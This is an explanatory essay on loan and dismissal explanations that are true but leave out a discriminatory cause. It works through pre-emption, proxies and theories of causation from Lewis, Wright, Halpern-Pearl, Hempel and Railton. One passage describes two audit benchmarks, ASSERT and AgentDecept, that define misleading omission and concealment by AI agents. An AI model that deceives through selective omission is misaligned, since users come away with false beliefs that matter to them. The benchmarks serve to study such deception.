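# Explanations that are true but misleading because they leave out a problematic cause

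## What makes an explanation true but misleading

An explanation of a decision can name a real cause and still mislead by leaving out another cause that should not have counted. The philosopher Neil McDonnell gives an example in *The Philosophy of X in XAI* (2023), where "XAI" stands for explainable artificial intelligence. A lender uses an AI system to assess loan applications, and the system rejects an applicant, P. When P asks why, the lender correctly answers that P's employment contract is too short. But P does not learn that the system would have rejected the application anyway because of P's ethnicity, a bias that McDonnell supposes came from skewed historical data.

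McDonnell finds two things wrong with the answer. It wrongly implies that a longer contract would change the verdict, but P could spend a year finding a permanent job, apply again and still be refused. It also hides that the system is flawed, since the problematic reasoning is "waiting in the wings".

This is awkward because such explanations exist partly to catch discrimination. McDonnell has in mind countries such as Germany and the United States, where lenders may not refuse a loan because of a protected characteristic and where, he says, rejected applicants have a right to an explanation. That right varies from place to place. The legal researcher Holli Sargeant (2026) notes that British consumers generally have no right to know why a credit application was rejected, while the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in early 2025 that people affected by automated decisions must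 get a genuine explanation of them.

### Features, proxies and causes

McDonnell's system is a classifier, a program that takes the recorded features of a case and returns a decision such as accept or reject. A feature is one item in the record, such as income, length of contract or postcode. A protected feature is one that the decision may not lawfully or properly depend on, such as sex or ethnicity.

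A classifier can still depend on a protected feature, such as ethnicity, after that feature is deleted from the data, because other features can carry the same information. Where people of one ethnicity mostly live in a few districts, a postcode reveals a good deal about ethnicity. A permitted feature that works in this way is called a proxy. *Fair and Adequate Explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which some combination of recorded features picks out exactly the people who have the protected feature.

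In everyday speech, a cause is anything that helped bring about an outcome. Lawyers often apply a stricter test, under which a factor is a "but-for" cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it, everything else being equal. The United States Supreme Court relied on this test in *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), a ruling on the dismissal of gay and transgender employees. The Court explained that the test is to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes. Events often have several but-for causes.

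P's refusal does not depend on either factor under the test. If only one of them changed, the system would still reject P because of the other, whether that was ethnicity or the short contract. McDonnell models the case on what philosophers call pre-emption, in which one cause produces the outcome while a backup cause, sufficient by itself, never acts. So a factor can be a cause without being a but-for cause, and "the contract was too short" can be true even though a longer contract would not have changed the decision.

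Applying the test to ethnicity raises a separate difficulty. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) imagines Nora, a Latina woman earning $40,000 whose mortgage application fails. One explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had earned $60,000. Another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. The second explanation requires imagining a Nora who differs only in race, and the paper argues against relying on that supposition because such categories are part of what characterises a person. For a classifier, the test has a clear meaning, which is changing one entry in the record, leaving the others alone and running the program again. It is less clear what the result shows about Nora herself, since her address, schooling and income might also have been different if she had not been Latina.

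### Three conditions

An explanation is true but misleading, in the sense that matters here, when all of the following hold:

1. The factor that the speaker cites is a cause of the outcome.
2. Another factor, which should not have counted, also stands behind the outcome or would have secured it anyway.
3. The hearer is likely to draw a false conclusion that matters to them.

The omitted factor is a backup in P's case, but it doesn't have to be. Asher and his co-authors describe a woman with an income of €50,000 whose bank refuses her a loan and tells her that she would have got it with an income of €100,000. This is true, but she would also have got the loan on her actual income if she had been a man. Either change would have reversed the decision, so her income and her sex are both but-for causes, and the bank mentioned only her income.

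*Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (2019) presents a method that searches for small changes to an applicant's record that would turn a trained model's refusal into an acceptance. The method found that one woman whom the model refused would have got the loan if she had been older, had a longer employment history, or been male. If a lender had told her only about her employment history, the explanation would have been true but would have left out the effect of her sex. For every woman the model had refused, the researchers found a successful change that switched her sex to male, and they concluded that the model was biased. The search revealed the bias only because someone looked at several explanations for the same refusal.

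Which conclusions matter depends on why people want an explanation. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 1. Why (not)?* (2024), a blog post, gives two reasons for wanting explanations of life-changing decisions: people want to find out whether someone has treated them unfairly, and they want to plan ahead. P draws the wrong conclusions about both. The woman with €50,000 is wrong only about fairness, because she thinks the bank holds everyone to the same standard. If she takes the bank's answer as advice and doubles her income, she will get the loan, assuming nothing else about her changes. An explanation can therefore be good advice and still hide an injustice.

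Whether an explanation is likely to mislead also depends on what the hearer already knows. McDonnell borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a pigeon, Sophie, trained to peck at all red patches and nothing else. She pecks at a scarlet patch. "Because the patch was scarlet" is a poor explanation, as it suggests that a crimson patch would not have worked. But if the laboratory has only scarlet and colourless patches, and everyone knows this, then crimson was never an option and the explanation misleads nobody. Similarly, in the loan case, an applicant who has already read an audit showing that the system rejects everybody of her ethnicity will not conclude from "your contract is too short" that a longer one would get her the loan.

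### A dismissal for lateness

People, as well as machines, can mislead in this way. Suppose a warehouse manager dismisses an employee, Daniel, and tells him it is because he was late nine times in two months. Daniel was late that often, but the manager also resents his religion. Whether the explanation is misleading depends on how, if at all, the resentment affected the decision to dismiss him.

Perhaps the manager only warns other employees with the same record. Then Daniel lost his job because of both his lateness and his religion, and if he hears only about the lateness, he will wrongly think that the manager would have dismissed any colleague with that record. Or perhaps the manager would have dismissed anyone for nine late arrivals, but had already decided to find a reason to dismiss Daniel by the end of the year because of his religion. Then Daniel will wrongly think that being punctual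 would have saved his job. But if the manager dislikes Daniel's religion, would have dismissed anyone with that record, and would have kept Daniel if he had been punctual, "you were late" is a fair explanation. The dislike makes the explanation misleading only if it contributed to the dismissal or would have led to one even if Daniel had been punctual.

People readily accept the manager's answer because it fits how they normally talk. According to OnLabor's *Opinion Summary Bostock v. Clayton County*, speakers do not naturally list every but-for cause of an event at work, though the causes they leave out remain relevant in law. The statute at issue in *Bostock* forbids dismissal because of religion, race, colour, sex or national origin, and the Supreme Court held that an employer cannot avoid liability just by citing some other factor that contributed. A law-review article, *Because of Bostock*,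 notes that discriminatory and non-discriminatory but-for causes can coexist. If the manager let others off with a warning for lateness, the employee's lateness and religion were both causes of the dismissal, and it is a mistake to ask which one it was.

### Falsehoods, rationalisations, lies and simplifications

Several other things can go wrong with an explanation, and it helps to keep them apart from the loan case.

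The simplest case is a false explanation, such as when the lender tells P that the contract was too short but the system does not use contracts in its decisions.

A rationalisation is an explanation that someone makes up afterwards because it is more palatable than the real one. For example, a recruiter turns down a candidate because of her accent and then decides that the reason was her thin CV, which played no part in the decision. P's short contract did play a part in the lender's decision, so checking the stated reason against the facts exposes the recruiter but may not expose the lender.

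Lying depends on what the speaker believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) reports that the most widely accepted definition of a lie is a statement by someone who does not believe it and who intends someone else to believe it. So a loan officer who thinks P's contract was fine but tells P it was too short is lying, even if the contract turns out to have been the cause.

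The loan case is closer to what the encyclopedia calls a palter, a truthful statement made in order to deceive. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Mary has not lied under the traditional definition, and Marsili reports in *Lying and Insincerity* that philosophers typically reserve the word for explicit assertions of what the speaker believes is false. But some philosophers count any statement made with the intention to deceive as a lie. By their definition, Mary is a liar, and so is an officer who knows about the ethnic bias and mentions only the contract.

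Mary intends to deceive John, but perhaps nobody at the lender intends to deceive P. The officer may be reading from a screen and know nothing of the bias, but that leaves P no better informed. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, the philosopher Ellin allows that people can inadvertently deceive others with true but misleading statements.

People who test AI systems for deception have answered the same question in different ways. *ASSERT* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing generative AI, defines a misleading omission as a selectively incomplete response that creates a material false impression. It leaves intent out of the definition because a transcript does not reveal it. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use software tools, also avoids claims about intent, but it counts an omission as concealment only if the agent knew the fact it withheld and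 the fact was material. If the officer knows nothing of the bias, his answer is a misleading omission under *ASSERT* but not concealment under *AgentDecept*. The broader definition fits the loan case better because P comes away with the same false belief whether or not the officer knew, though what he knew affects how much he is to blame.

Lastly, some simplifications are harmless. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) gives the example of a driver who says the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch pedal. His explanation leaves out nearly all the physics and mechanics of the car, but a listener who acts on it will press the pedal next time, and the engine will keep running.

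### Why "incomplete" is not yet a criticism

Every causal explanation is incomplete, so incompleteness alone does not make the lender's explanation bad. In *Causal Explanation*, the philosopher David Lewis considers a car crash in which the road was icy, a tyre was bald, the driver was drunk, the corner was blind and another car was coming. Each of these causes has causes of its own, which are also causes of the crash, and so on back through the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Nobody could list them all or would want to hear the full list. Lewis says that questions about why something happened inevitably get partial answers.

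A longer answer does not always serve the hearer better. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the FCA, the British financial regulator, describes an experiment in which extra information about the inner workings of a credit algorithm could impair people's ability to challenge errors. The regulator cautions that the result may be specific to its experiment.

So a critic has to say which omissions are faults. As Asher and colleagues put it, "not just any partiality will do". The second of the two Cardiff posts proposes that leaving out a detail is a fault when it affects which "point of intervention" the explanation selects, meaning the change to the input that would have produced the outcome the hearer wanted. This rule gives the right result for the clutch pedal and for P, whom the lender has sent to get a longer contract that won't help. But it doesn't count the bank's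 omission as a fault in the case of the woman with €50,000, because a higher income really would get her the loan and mentioning her sex would not give her anything better to do. Her complaint is about fairness, which the rule doesn't cover because it considers only what helps the hearer plan.

Lewis lists ways an act of explaining can be unsatisfactory, and two of them apply to the bank's answer to her. The information may not be the sort the hearer most wants, or the explainer may fail to correct a mistaken belief the hearer already has about the causes. She presumably assumed that her sex made no difference, and the bank did not correct her.

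Even a complete causal history might not be enough for P. On Lewis's account, the causal history of an event contains the things on which it depended, directly or through a chain of steps. It does not include a backup cause that did not take effect. A lender could therefore tell P everything in the causal history of the refusal without mentioning that ethnicity would have produced the same result. P also needs to know what the system would have done if the contract had been longer.

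## How a second cause can stand behind the one cited

What a lender's system would have done with a slightly different applicant depends on how its rule combines the features in the record. Three small rules cover the main possibilities:

- Rule A refuses a loan if income is low and the applicant is a woman.
- Rule B refuses a loan if the contract is short or the applicant belongs to a particular ethnic group.
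- Rule C refuses a loan if income is low and either debt is high or the applicant is a woman.

Assume in each case that the applicant has every feature the rule mentions, so the system refuses.

Rule A is the rule in Asher and colleagues' case of the woman with €50,000, if "low" means less than €100,000. Rule B is the rule in P's case. The rules differ only in whether they use "and" or "or", but this changes two of the four rows below.

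| Low income (A) or short contract (B) | Woman (A) or member of the ethnic group (B) | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | refuse | refuse |
| yes | no | accept | refuse |
| no | yes | accept | refuse |
| no | no | accept | accept |

Both applicants are in the top row. Under Rule A, changing either feature moves the woman to a row where the system accepts her, so her income and her sex are both but-for causes. They are also joint causes, since neither would have led to her refusal without the other. "Because your income is low" is strictly true, but it leaves out that this income counts against her only because she is a woman.

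Under Rule B, P gets the loan only if both features change, so neither is a but-for cause of the denial. Someone who changed one entry in P's record at a time would conclude that neither feature mattered, even though together they fully determine the decision.

The word "overdetermined" has two meanings that are easy to confuse here. Asher and colleagues use it for a decision that at least two different minimal changes would reverse, which fits only Rule A. Philosophers of causation use it for an outcome with two or more causes that were each sufficient, which fits only Rule B. The difference matters for detecting bias, because Asher and colleagues count a decision as depending on a prejudicial factor only if changing that factor alone would change the decision. An auditor using their definition would find the bias in the woman's refusal but not in P's. To find it, the auditor would have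 to apply the definition to a different applicant who has a long contract.

Rule C mixes the two structures.

| Low income | High debt | Woman | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refuse |
| yes | yes | no | refuse |
| yes | no | yes | refuse |
| yes | no | no | accept |
| no | yes or no | yes or no | accept |

The applicant is in the top row again. Her low income is a but-for cause, because the system accepts anyone whose income is high enough. Her debt and her sex are not, because either one, combined with her low income, is enough for a refusal. If the lender tells her that her income is too low, she has good advice, and a man with the same income and debt would have heard the same thing. If the lender tells her that her debt is too high, she may spend years paying it off and apply again. She will then be in the third row, and the system will refuse her again. Her case will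 now be a Rule A case, with her sex as a but-for cause, because a man with her income and no debt would get the loan.

### Two programs for the same rule

A programmer could write Rule B in at least two ways. One program checks the contract first and refuses the applicant if the contract is short. It checks ethnicity only if the contract passes. Another program adds up points, as many credit scorecards do. It gives one point for a short contract and one for belonging to the ethnic group, and refuses anyone with at least one point.

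The same points would give a version of Rule A if the programmer used low income and sex as the features and raised the threshold to two. *What caused what?* (2017), a paper on measuring causation in networks, makes the same observation about a standard example, a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. A sum with a threshold can represent the fire whether it needs both sources or only one.

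| Contract | In the ethnic group | Sequence of checks | Sum of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| short | yes | refuses at the contract check | 2 points, refuses |
| short | no | refuses at the contract check | 1 point, refuses |
| long | yes | refuses at the ethnicity check | 1 point, refuses |
| long | no | accepts | 0 points, accepts |

The programs make the same decision in every row, but they reach P's decision differently. In the sequence, the short contract ends the process and the ethnicity check never runs, so this is pre-emption, with ethnicity as the backup cause. In the sum, both features add to P's score and either would have been enough without the other, which makes this overdetermination without pre-emption.

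Nobody can tell the programs apart from their decisions alone, however many test applications they submit. They would need the code, a log of its steps, or an accidental clue such as how long each decision takes. But if an application with a long contract and the relevant ethnicity fails, and the same application with a different ethnicity succeeds, the tester knows that the system discriminates and that a longer contract won't help P. The tester still can't find out whether ethnicity affected the decision in P's own case.

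### Lewis's chains

"Because the contract was short" fails the but-for test under Rule B, so if it is true, something other than but-for dependence must make it true. Lewis (1973) argues in *Causation* that one event can cause another that would have happened anyway. He says that an event depends on an earlier one if it would not have happened without it, and that one event causes another if a chain of events links them, each depending on the one before, even if the last doesn't depend on the first.

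The sequence of checks contains such a chain. P's short contract leads the contract check to issue a refusal message, and the message leads to a letter refusing P the loan. The message depends on the contract, because with a longer contract any refusal message would have come from the ethnicity check instead. The letter depends on the message, because the program has then stopped and the ethnicity check can no longer run, so if the message had got lost, P would not have received a refusal. The short contract therefore caused the refusal, even though P would also have received one with a longer contract.

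To work out what would have happened without the message, Lewis keeps the earlier events as they were, including the short contract, and supposes that the contract somehow failed to trigger the message. He rejects reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause, so he would not infer from the missing message that the contract must have been long and that the ethnicity check would then have refused P anyway.

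This answer works only if the backup is cut off at some point before the refusal. That doesn't happen in a famous counterexample, which McDonnell applies to the loan case. In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) describes Billy and Suzy both throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be. If Suzy's rock had vanished an inch from the glass, Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on her throw or on any stage of her rock's flight. The 1973 theory therefore wrongly implies that her throw didn't cause the shattering.

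A lender's software could have this structure too. Suppose it starts the contract check and the ethnicity check together, and cancels whichever is still running once it has issued a refusal. The contract check finishes first, and the software refuses P. If the contract check's message had been lost, the ethnicity check would have finished and led to a refusal a fraction of a second later. The short contract plainly caused P's refusal, but the 1973 theory implies that it did not.

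McDonnell describes the reply that the bottle's shattering at exactly that moment, rather than slightly later, did depend on Suzy. Similarly, the refusal of P's loan at a particular moment, with the code for short contracts attached, depended on the contract. But P asked a different question, why the system refused the loan rather than granting it, and that did not depend on the contract.

Lewis later found cases of pre-emption in which nothing interrupts the backup. A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who must obey the senior officer, advance. Lewis thinks they advance because of the major's order, although they heard both orders and would have obeyed the sergeant if the major had been silent. He calls this trumping. Similarly, a lender might complete both checks but give the contract check priority whenever it results in a refusal. By analogy, the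 contract would be the cause and ethnicity only a backup, though the analogy is less convincing when the ethnicity check has also resulted in a refusal and the lender has only given it lower priority.

The case where the lender's program adds up points is harder for Lewis, because neither feature takes effect before the other or overrides it. In 1973 he left such cases aside, saying he had no firm opinions about them. In the later paper he still thinks it unclear whether each factor is a cause or only the combination is, but he is sure that one can't be a cause if the other isn't. So a lender with such a program can't defend its answer by saying that the contract was the cause and ethnicity was not.

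### Wright's test

Legal scholars handle outcomes with more than one sufficient cause differently. According to *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law*, Richard Wright set out their approach in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré and by the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Wright defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set, or NESS. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars thought Wright's account improved on Hart and Honoré's.

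Under the test, a factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and was sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that factor. Under Rule A, the set has to contain both low income and sex, because neither guarantees a refusal without the other, so both are causes. Under Rule B, a short contract is sufficient by itself, so it is the only member of its set and is a cause. It is a cause even though ethnicity would also have been sufficient, because the test requires only that a factor be necessary within its own set.

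If the program adds up points, the same reasoning makes ethnicity a cause. If the program stops at the contract, ethnicity should not count as a cause, because the ethnicity check never ran. Yet belonging to the ethnic group would have been sufficient for a refusal in that program too. Lewis raised this difficulty in 1973 against the general approach that Wright's test belongs to. A pre-empted backup can be part of a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the effect, even though the backup caused nothing.

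Wright answers by distinguishing causal sufficiency from sufficiency that only lets someone deduce the effect. Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* that a set is causally sufficient only if its members satisfy every condition in a causal law that produces the effect, or in a series of such laws. In the sequence of checks, under one law a short contract leads to a refusal. Under another, the relevant ethnicity leads to a refusal, but only if the contract check has not already produced one, and in P's case it has. So the contract is a cause of P's refusal and ethnicity isn't.

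The test therefore gives the right answers as long as the person applying it already knows how the program works. Neyers (2004), in a mailing-list message titled *Loss of a Chance et al*, makes this point about Wright's method, which requires one to decide first whether the causes overlapped or one pre-empted the other. A poisoner does not cause a death if someone shoots the victim before the poison can work, even though the poison would have killed. A doctor can often establish the order of events in such a case, but P has only a letter to go on.

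Beckers also finds an odd consequence in the test, which P's case illustrates. Suppose P gets a permanent contract and applies again. The program accepts the contract, then checks ethnicity and refuses the application. The ethnicity check produced the refusal, but it ran only because the contract passed. Wright allows causes to work through a series of steps, so P's permanent contract counts as a cause of the second refusal. Lewis's chains have the same consequence. Beckers calls the matching result for Suzy unacceptable, because it would make Suzy's not throwing a cause of the bottle's shattering when Billy's rock breaks it.

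Beckers's revised test fixes this by comparing routes. A factor is a cause if it leads to the effect along some route, and if changing it would not have led to the effect along that same route or a part of it. P's short contract led to the first refusal through the contract check alone, while a long contract would have led there through both checks. The short contract therefore changed how the refusal came about, so it counts as a cause. The long contract doesn't, because a short one would have led to a refusal along part of its route. The test gives the answers most people would want in both cases. It also shows that calling something a cause implies little, since a factor can qualify by changing how P is refused without changing whether P is refused.

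### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation using structural equations, in which a variable stands for each relevant fact and an equation states how its value depends on the others. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008) keeps the but-for test but allows it to be applied under a contingency, a supposition about the other variables. If two fires are approaching a house, whether the house burns down does not depend on the first fire to arrive, because the second would burn it down anyway. It does depend on the first fire under the contingency that firefighters reach the house after the first fire and before the second.

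Without some restriction on contingencies, this would make Billy's throw a cause too, because the shattering depends on it if Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl published one restriction in 2001 and a stricter one in 2005. In both versions, the contingency may give other variables values they did not actually have, as long as the supposed cause is still enough for the effect under that contingency. It must remain enough even when some of the variables that carry its influence, such as whether Billy's rock hits the bottle, return to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires it to remain enough when only part of the contingency holds. Halpern and Pearl added this because of a case in which one man loads another's gun, the other doesn't fire, and a third man shoots the prisoner. On the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death.

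Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, proposes something simpler. On his modified definition, a factor or combination of factors is a cause of an outcome if:

1. the factor and the outcome both occurred;
2. changing the factor would have prevented the outcome, with some set of the other variables, possibly none, frozen at the values they actually had;
3. no smaller part of the factor meets the first two conditions.

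The definitions agree about Rule A, because a but-for cause is a cause on all of them. Low income and sex both qualify.

Under Rule B with a sum of points, the definitions give different results. The 2001 and 2005 versions let us suppose that P does not belong to the ethnic group. The refusal then depends on the contract, so the contract is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is ethnicity. The modified definition lets us hold ethnicity fixed only at its actual value, and then P would be refused even with a longer contract. Preventing the refusal requires changing both features, so the two together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern thinks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes in this sense.

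*What caused what?* gives nearly the opposite verdict. When the outcome needs both factors, as under Rule A, the pair is the cause. When either is enough, as under Rule B, one factor or the other is the cause, and nothing determines which. The paper suggests that Halpern's modified definition arguably gets the two structures the wrong way round. Halpern sees it as an advantage that his definition distinguishes them, since the earlier versions call each factor a cause under both rules. The dispute matters little for the lender, because none of these accounts singles out the contract over ethnicity when the program adds up points.

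To model the sequence of checks, we need another variable in the equations, recording whether the ethnicity check issued a refusal. It didn't, because it never ran. If we hold that variable at its actual value and lengthen the contract, P gets the loan, so the contract is a cause on the modified definition. Changing P's ethnicity makes no difference, whichever variables we hold fixed, because the contract is still short. Halpern adds a similar variable to the forest fire example and finds that, on all three versions of the definition, only the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one.

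To make the lender's "because" true, one has to imagine that P has a long contract and that the ethnicity check still doesn't run. In fact, whenever P's contract passes, the program runs the ethnicity check and refuses the loan. The definition is a reasonable account of what caused the refusal, but P would be badly mistaken to use it to predict the outcome of the next application.

Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of variables can change what counts as a cause. They see this as an advantage because people can then argue about which model better represents the facts. There may be no settled answer for a forest fire, but there usually is one for a simple program, because the code determines whether the ethnicity check runs, and someone who can read the code can choose the right equations.

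The same framework defines an explanation relative to what the hearer already knows. Roughly, an explanation adds just enough information to identify a cause despite the hearer's uncertainty about what happened. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* applies this definition to a fire with two possible arsonists. If either match is enough to start the fire, "arsonist 1 did it" is an explanation by itself. If the fire needs both matches, and the hearer knows there could have been other sources such as lightning, only naming both arsonists is an explanation. Similarly, for loans, "your contract was short" can be an explanation under Rule B, while "your income was low" can fall short of one under Rule A. Yet the applicant under Rule A is the one who can act on what the lender tells her.

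These accounts agree more than they seem to. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on Wright's test matches the Halpern-Pearl definition, and says these conditions hold in all the examples he and Pearl considered. Beckers objects that Halpern's version of the test is not faithful to Wright's, but in cases of pre-emption he too treats the factor that corresponds to the contract as the cause. So if P's lender runs a sequence of checks, ethnicity is not among the causes of the refusal. If the lender adds up points, ethnicity is as much a cause as the contract, and an explanation that omits it leaves out part of the cause. P can't tell which method the lender used, and P's chances with a longer contract are equally bad in both cases.

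### Causes further upstream

In Rules A, B and C, the problematic factor is another condition in the same rule as the cited factor. It can also be a cause of the cited factor. For example, an imaginary company has 100 men and 100 women, and pays everyone in the same job the same salary.

| | Men | Women | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80 | 20 | €60,000 |
| Assistants | 20 | 80 | €40,000 |
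| Average pay | €56,000 | €44,000 | |

The men earn €12,000 more on average. The company says occupation explains the gap, and statistically it does, because the gap disappears when one compares engineers with engineers and assistants with assistants. Occupation is also a real cause of each person's pay, since an assistant who became an engineer would earn €20,000 more.

Now suppose that 80 of the women had the same qualifications as the 80 male engineers and applied for the same job, but a manager made 60 of them assistants because they were women. Without his decisions, the company would have 80 female engineers, and men and women would have equal average pay. It is still true that women earn less on average because fewer of them are engineers, but discrimination caused that difference in occupation and therefore the entire pay gap.

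For those 60 women, being a woman is a but-for cause of their pay. It led to the assistant's job, which led to the salary, so it is a cause on Lewis's account, on Wright's and on all three Halpern-Pearl definitions. In P's case under the sequence of checks, by contrast, ethnicity had no effect. A full causal history of the women's pay would include the discrimination, but the company's explanation leaves it out because it starts too late.

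Whether a test reveals the discrimination depends on what the tester holds fixed. If she keeps each person's job the same and changes only their sex, their pay won't change, and the company will seem fair. If she changes their sex before the manager assigns the jobs, 60 of the women become engineers. "Everything else being equal" is therefore ambiguous, because one of the other things may be the means by which sex affected pay. The payroll can't show whether the manager discriminated, because it would look the same if the manager had been fair and 60 of the women had preferred the assistants' jobs.

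The bank's answer to the woman earning €50,000 could also leave out a cause of her low income. Suppose the bank doesn't use Rule A, but refuses everyone who earns less than €100,000. It would then also refuse a man with her income. But if her employer has kept her out of a job paying €100,000 because she is a woman, her sex is again a but-for cause of the refusal, through her income. The bank gives her the same true explanation as before, although the discrimination now comes from her employer.

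Proxies can also hide discrimination upstream. Suppose a lender deletes ethnicity from its records and changes Rule B to refuse anyone with a short contract or an address in district 7 or 9. If everyone in those districts belongs to the ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does, the new rule makes the same decision as the old one for every real applicant. An address in district 7 is itself a cause of refusal, since changing the recorded address of an applicant with a long contract to one outside both districts would reverse the decision.

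It doesn't follow that ethnicity is a cause, since something can carry information without being part of a causal chain. Lewis's example is a barometer, whose reading falls before a storm but doesn't bring the storm about. How ethnicity relates to a refusal based on the district depends on why the group's members live there and why the rule penalises it:

- If landlords elsewhere turned them away, ethnicity led to the address and the address led to the refusal, as sex led to occupation in the company.
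- If the lender trained its classifier on the decisions of prejudiced loan officers, who refused people from those districts because of their ethnicity, then discrimination produced the rule rather than the applicant's address.
- If the lender avoids the districts because they flood and the houses there make poor security, and the group's members live there for unrelated reasons, the district is informative about ethnicity but ethnicity did not cause the refusal.

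In all of these cases, the lender can truthfully tell an applicant with a long contract that the address was the reason. Changing entries in the record will confirm this each time, because the cases differ only in how the applicant came to live in the district and how the rule came to include the district.

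## What philosophers mean by an incomplete explanation

An applicant who learns that she was refused a loan because of her address, contract or income has part of an explanation. Philosophers of science have disagreed since the 1940s about what a complete explanation would include. They mostly had physics and history in mind, but the three loan rules are good test cases for their theories because each rule is short enough to state in full and we know exactly what an answer has left out.

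### Hempel's arguments from laws

Carl Hempel, whose theory dominated the subject for decades, thought that a complete explanation is an argument. In Lewis's summary, the premises are laws and particular facts, all true, and the conclusion is that the event took place. Removing any premise would make the argument invalid.

Hempel knew that people rarely explain things this way, and in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) he described several ways in which ordinary explanations fall short. Some only omit what everyone takes for granted. "The butter melted because I put it in a hot pan" leaves out the law that butter melts when heated. Others are explanation sketches, which indicate only vaguely which laws and facts matter and need further research to complete. Hempel thought that most explanations in history were like this. An explanation can also be partial, when it explains something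 less specific than what happened. Freud once wrote "October" for "September" in a diary date, and attributed the slip to his wish that a patient due in October would come sooner. Hempel objected that the wish would lead us to expect some slip that expressed it, but not this particular one.

By Hempel's standard, the bank's answer under Rule A is incomplete. For "Your income is low" to explain the refusal, there would have to be a law that the system refuses everyone with a low income. There isn't, because the system accepts men on the same income. The argument becomes valid only when we add that the applicant is a woman, so anyone who insists on the full argument will discover the discrimination.

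Under Rule B, the lender's answer is complete. The system refuses everyone with a short contract, and P has one, so the refusal follows. Hempel discussed a case with the same structure, in which somebody heats and stretches a copper rod at the same time. Either alone would have lengthened it. He argued that if we only want to know why the rod got longer, each factor gives a complete explanation, even though the other also contributed. By the same reasoning, P has nothing to complain about. Nor does the woman under Rule C if the lender tells her that she has a low income and a high debt, since the system refuses everyone with both.

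Hempel's theory would also let P's lender cite ethnicity and leave out the contract, even if the program stopped at the contract check and never checked ethnicity. Lewis objects to both this theory and the approach behind Wright's test because a pre-empted backup can satisfy them without having caused anything.

### Railton's ideal text and Lewis's causal history

Hempel compared a vague statement of a cause to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere. The note is useful, but its holder does not yet have any treasure. Lewis replies that the treasure is more like coins from a shipwreck, scattered over the sea bed. Nobody will ever find them all, but each one is worth having. He thinks that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. People can have more or less of this information, and only the entire history counts as complete.

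Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, takes a similar view but measures answers against what he calls an ideal explanatory text. This text would describe the whole network of causes leading to the event, the laws behind every link, the derivation of those laws from deeper theory, and the mechanisms at every level of detail. If time is infinitely divisible, the text would be infinitely long. Nobody has to write it, because scientists only want to be able to fill in any part of it. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it helps someone who doesn't know the text answer questions about it. "The Geiger counter is clicking because the rock contains uranium" gives one central feature of the text, so it explains something, but far less than a physics textbook would. Railton admits that "the ideal text contains more than a hundred words" would also count as explanatory,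 though he ranks it near the very bottom.

The ideal text for P's refusal would arguably mention ethnicity even if the program never checked it. The text has to explain why a short contract leads to a refusal, and the reason is Rule B, half of which is about ethnicity. Railton also counts some information about what would have happened as explanatory. Suppose that, according to some explanation of the First World War, a world war would have happened even if no bomb had gone off in Sarajevo. This tells us that the outcome of the causal process did not depend on one event. "The system would have refused you anyway" is the same kind of information. Railton can therefore treat the lender's silence as an omission from the explanation, whereas for Lewis a backup that never acted is not part of the causal history.

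Lewis does allow for negative information. If a CIA man was there when a statesman dropped dead, the right explanation of his presence may be that it was a coincidence, which rules out a plot in the causal history. If the CIA did play a part, and the hearer most wants to know about that, the explainer would do well to say so. This advice works for the woman under Rule A, because her sex was among the causes, but it works badly for P if the program checks the contract first. If P asked whether ethnicity had anything to do with the refusal, the lender could truthfully answer that it did not, and P would be more misled than before.

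Neither Railton nor Lewis offers a special rule for choosing what to include in an explanation. Railton says explainers fit the information to the needs of the context. Lewis thinks the standards are the same as for telling someone about any large, complicated structure, such as Melbourne's rail and tram network.

### Rather than what?

Stating an alternative is one way to narrow down what the hearer wants to know. Bas van Fraassen argues in *The Scientific Image* (1980) that every why-question contrasts what happened with alternatives, at least implicitly. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why Adam ate it rather than Eve, why he ate the apple rather than a pear, or why he ate it rather than throwing it away. The context also determines which kinds of factors are relevant. A good answer favours what happened over the alternatives. On this view, an explanation is a better or worse answer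 to a particular question about an event, and there is no complete explanation of the event as such.

The philosopher Wesley Salmon objected that this leaves too much to context. According to Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, he complained that a purely pragmatic theory cannot incorporate objective relations of relevance, and suggested that Railton's ideal text could help. His complaint matters in the loan cases because a lender that may decide what counts as relevant can announce that its letters deal only with financial criteria, which makes its answer about P's contract complete by definition.

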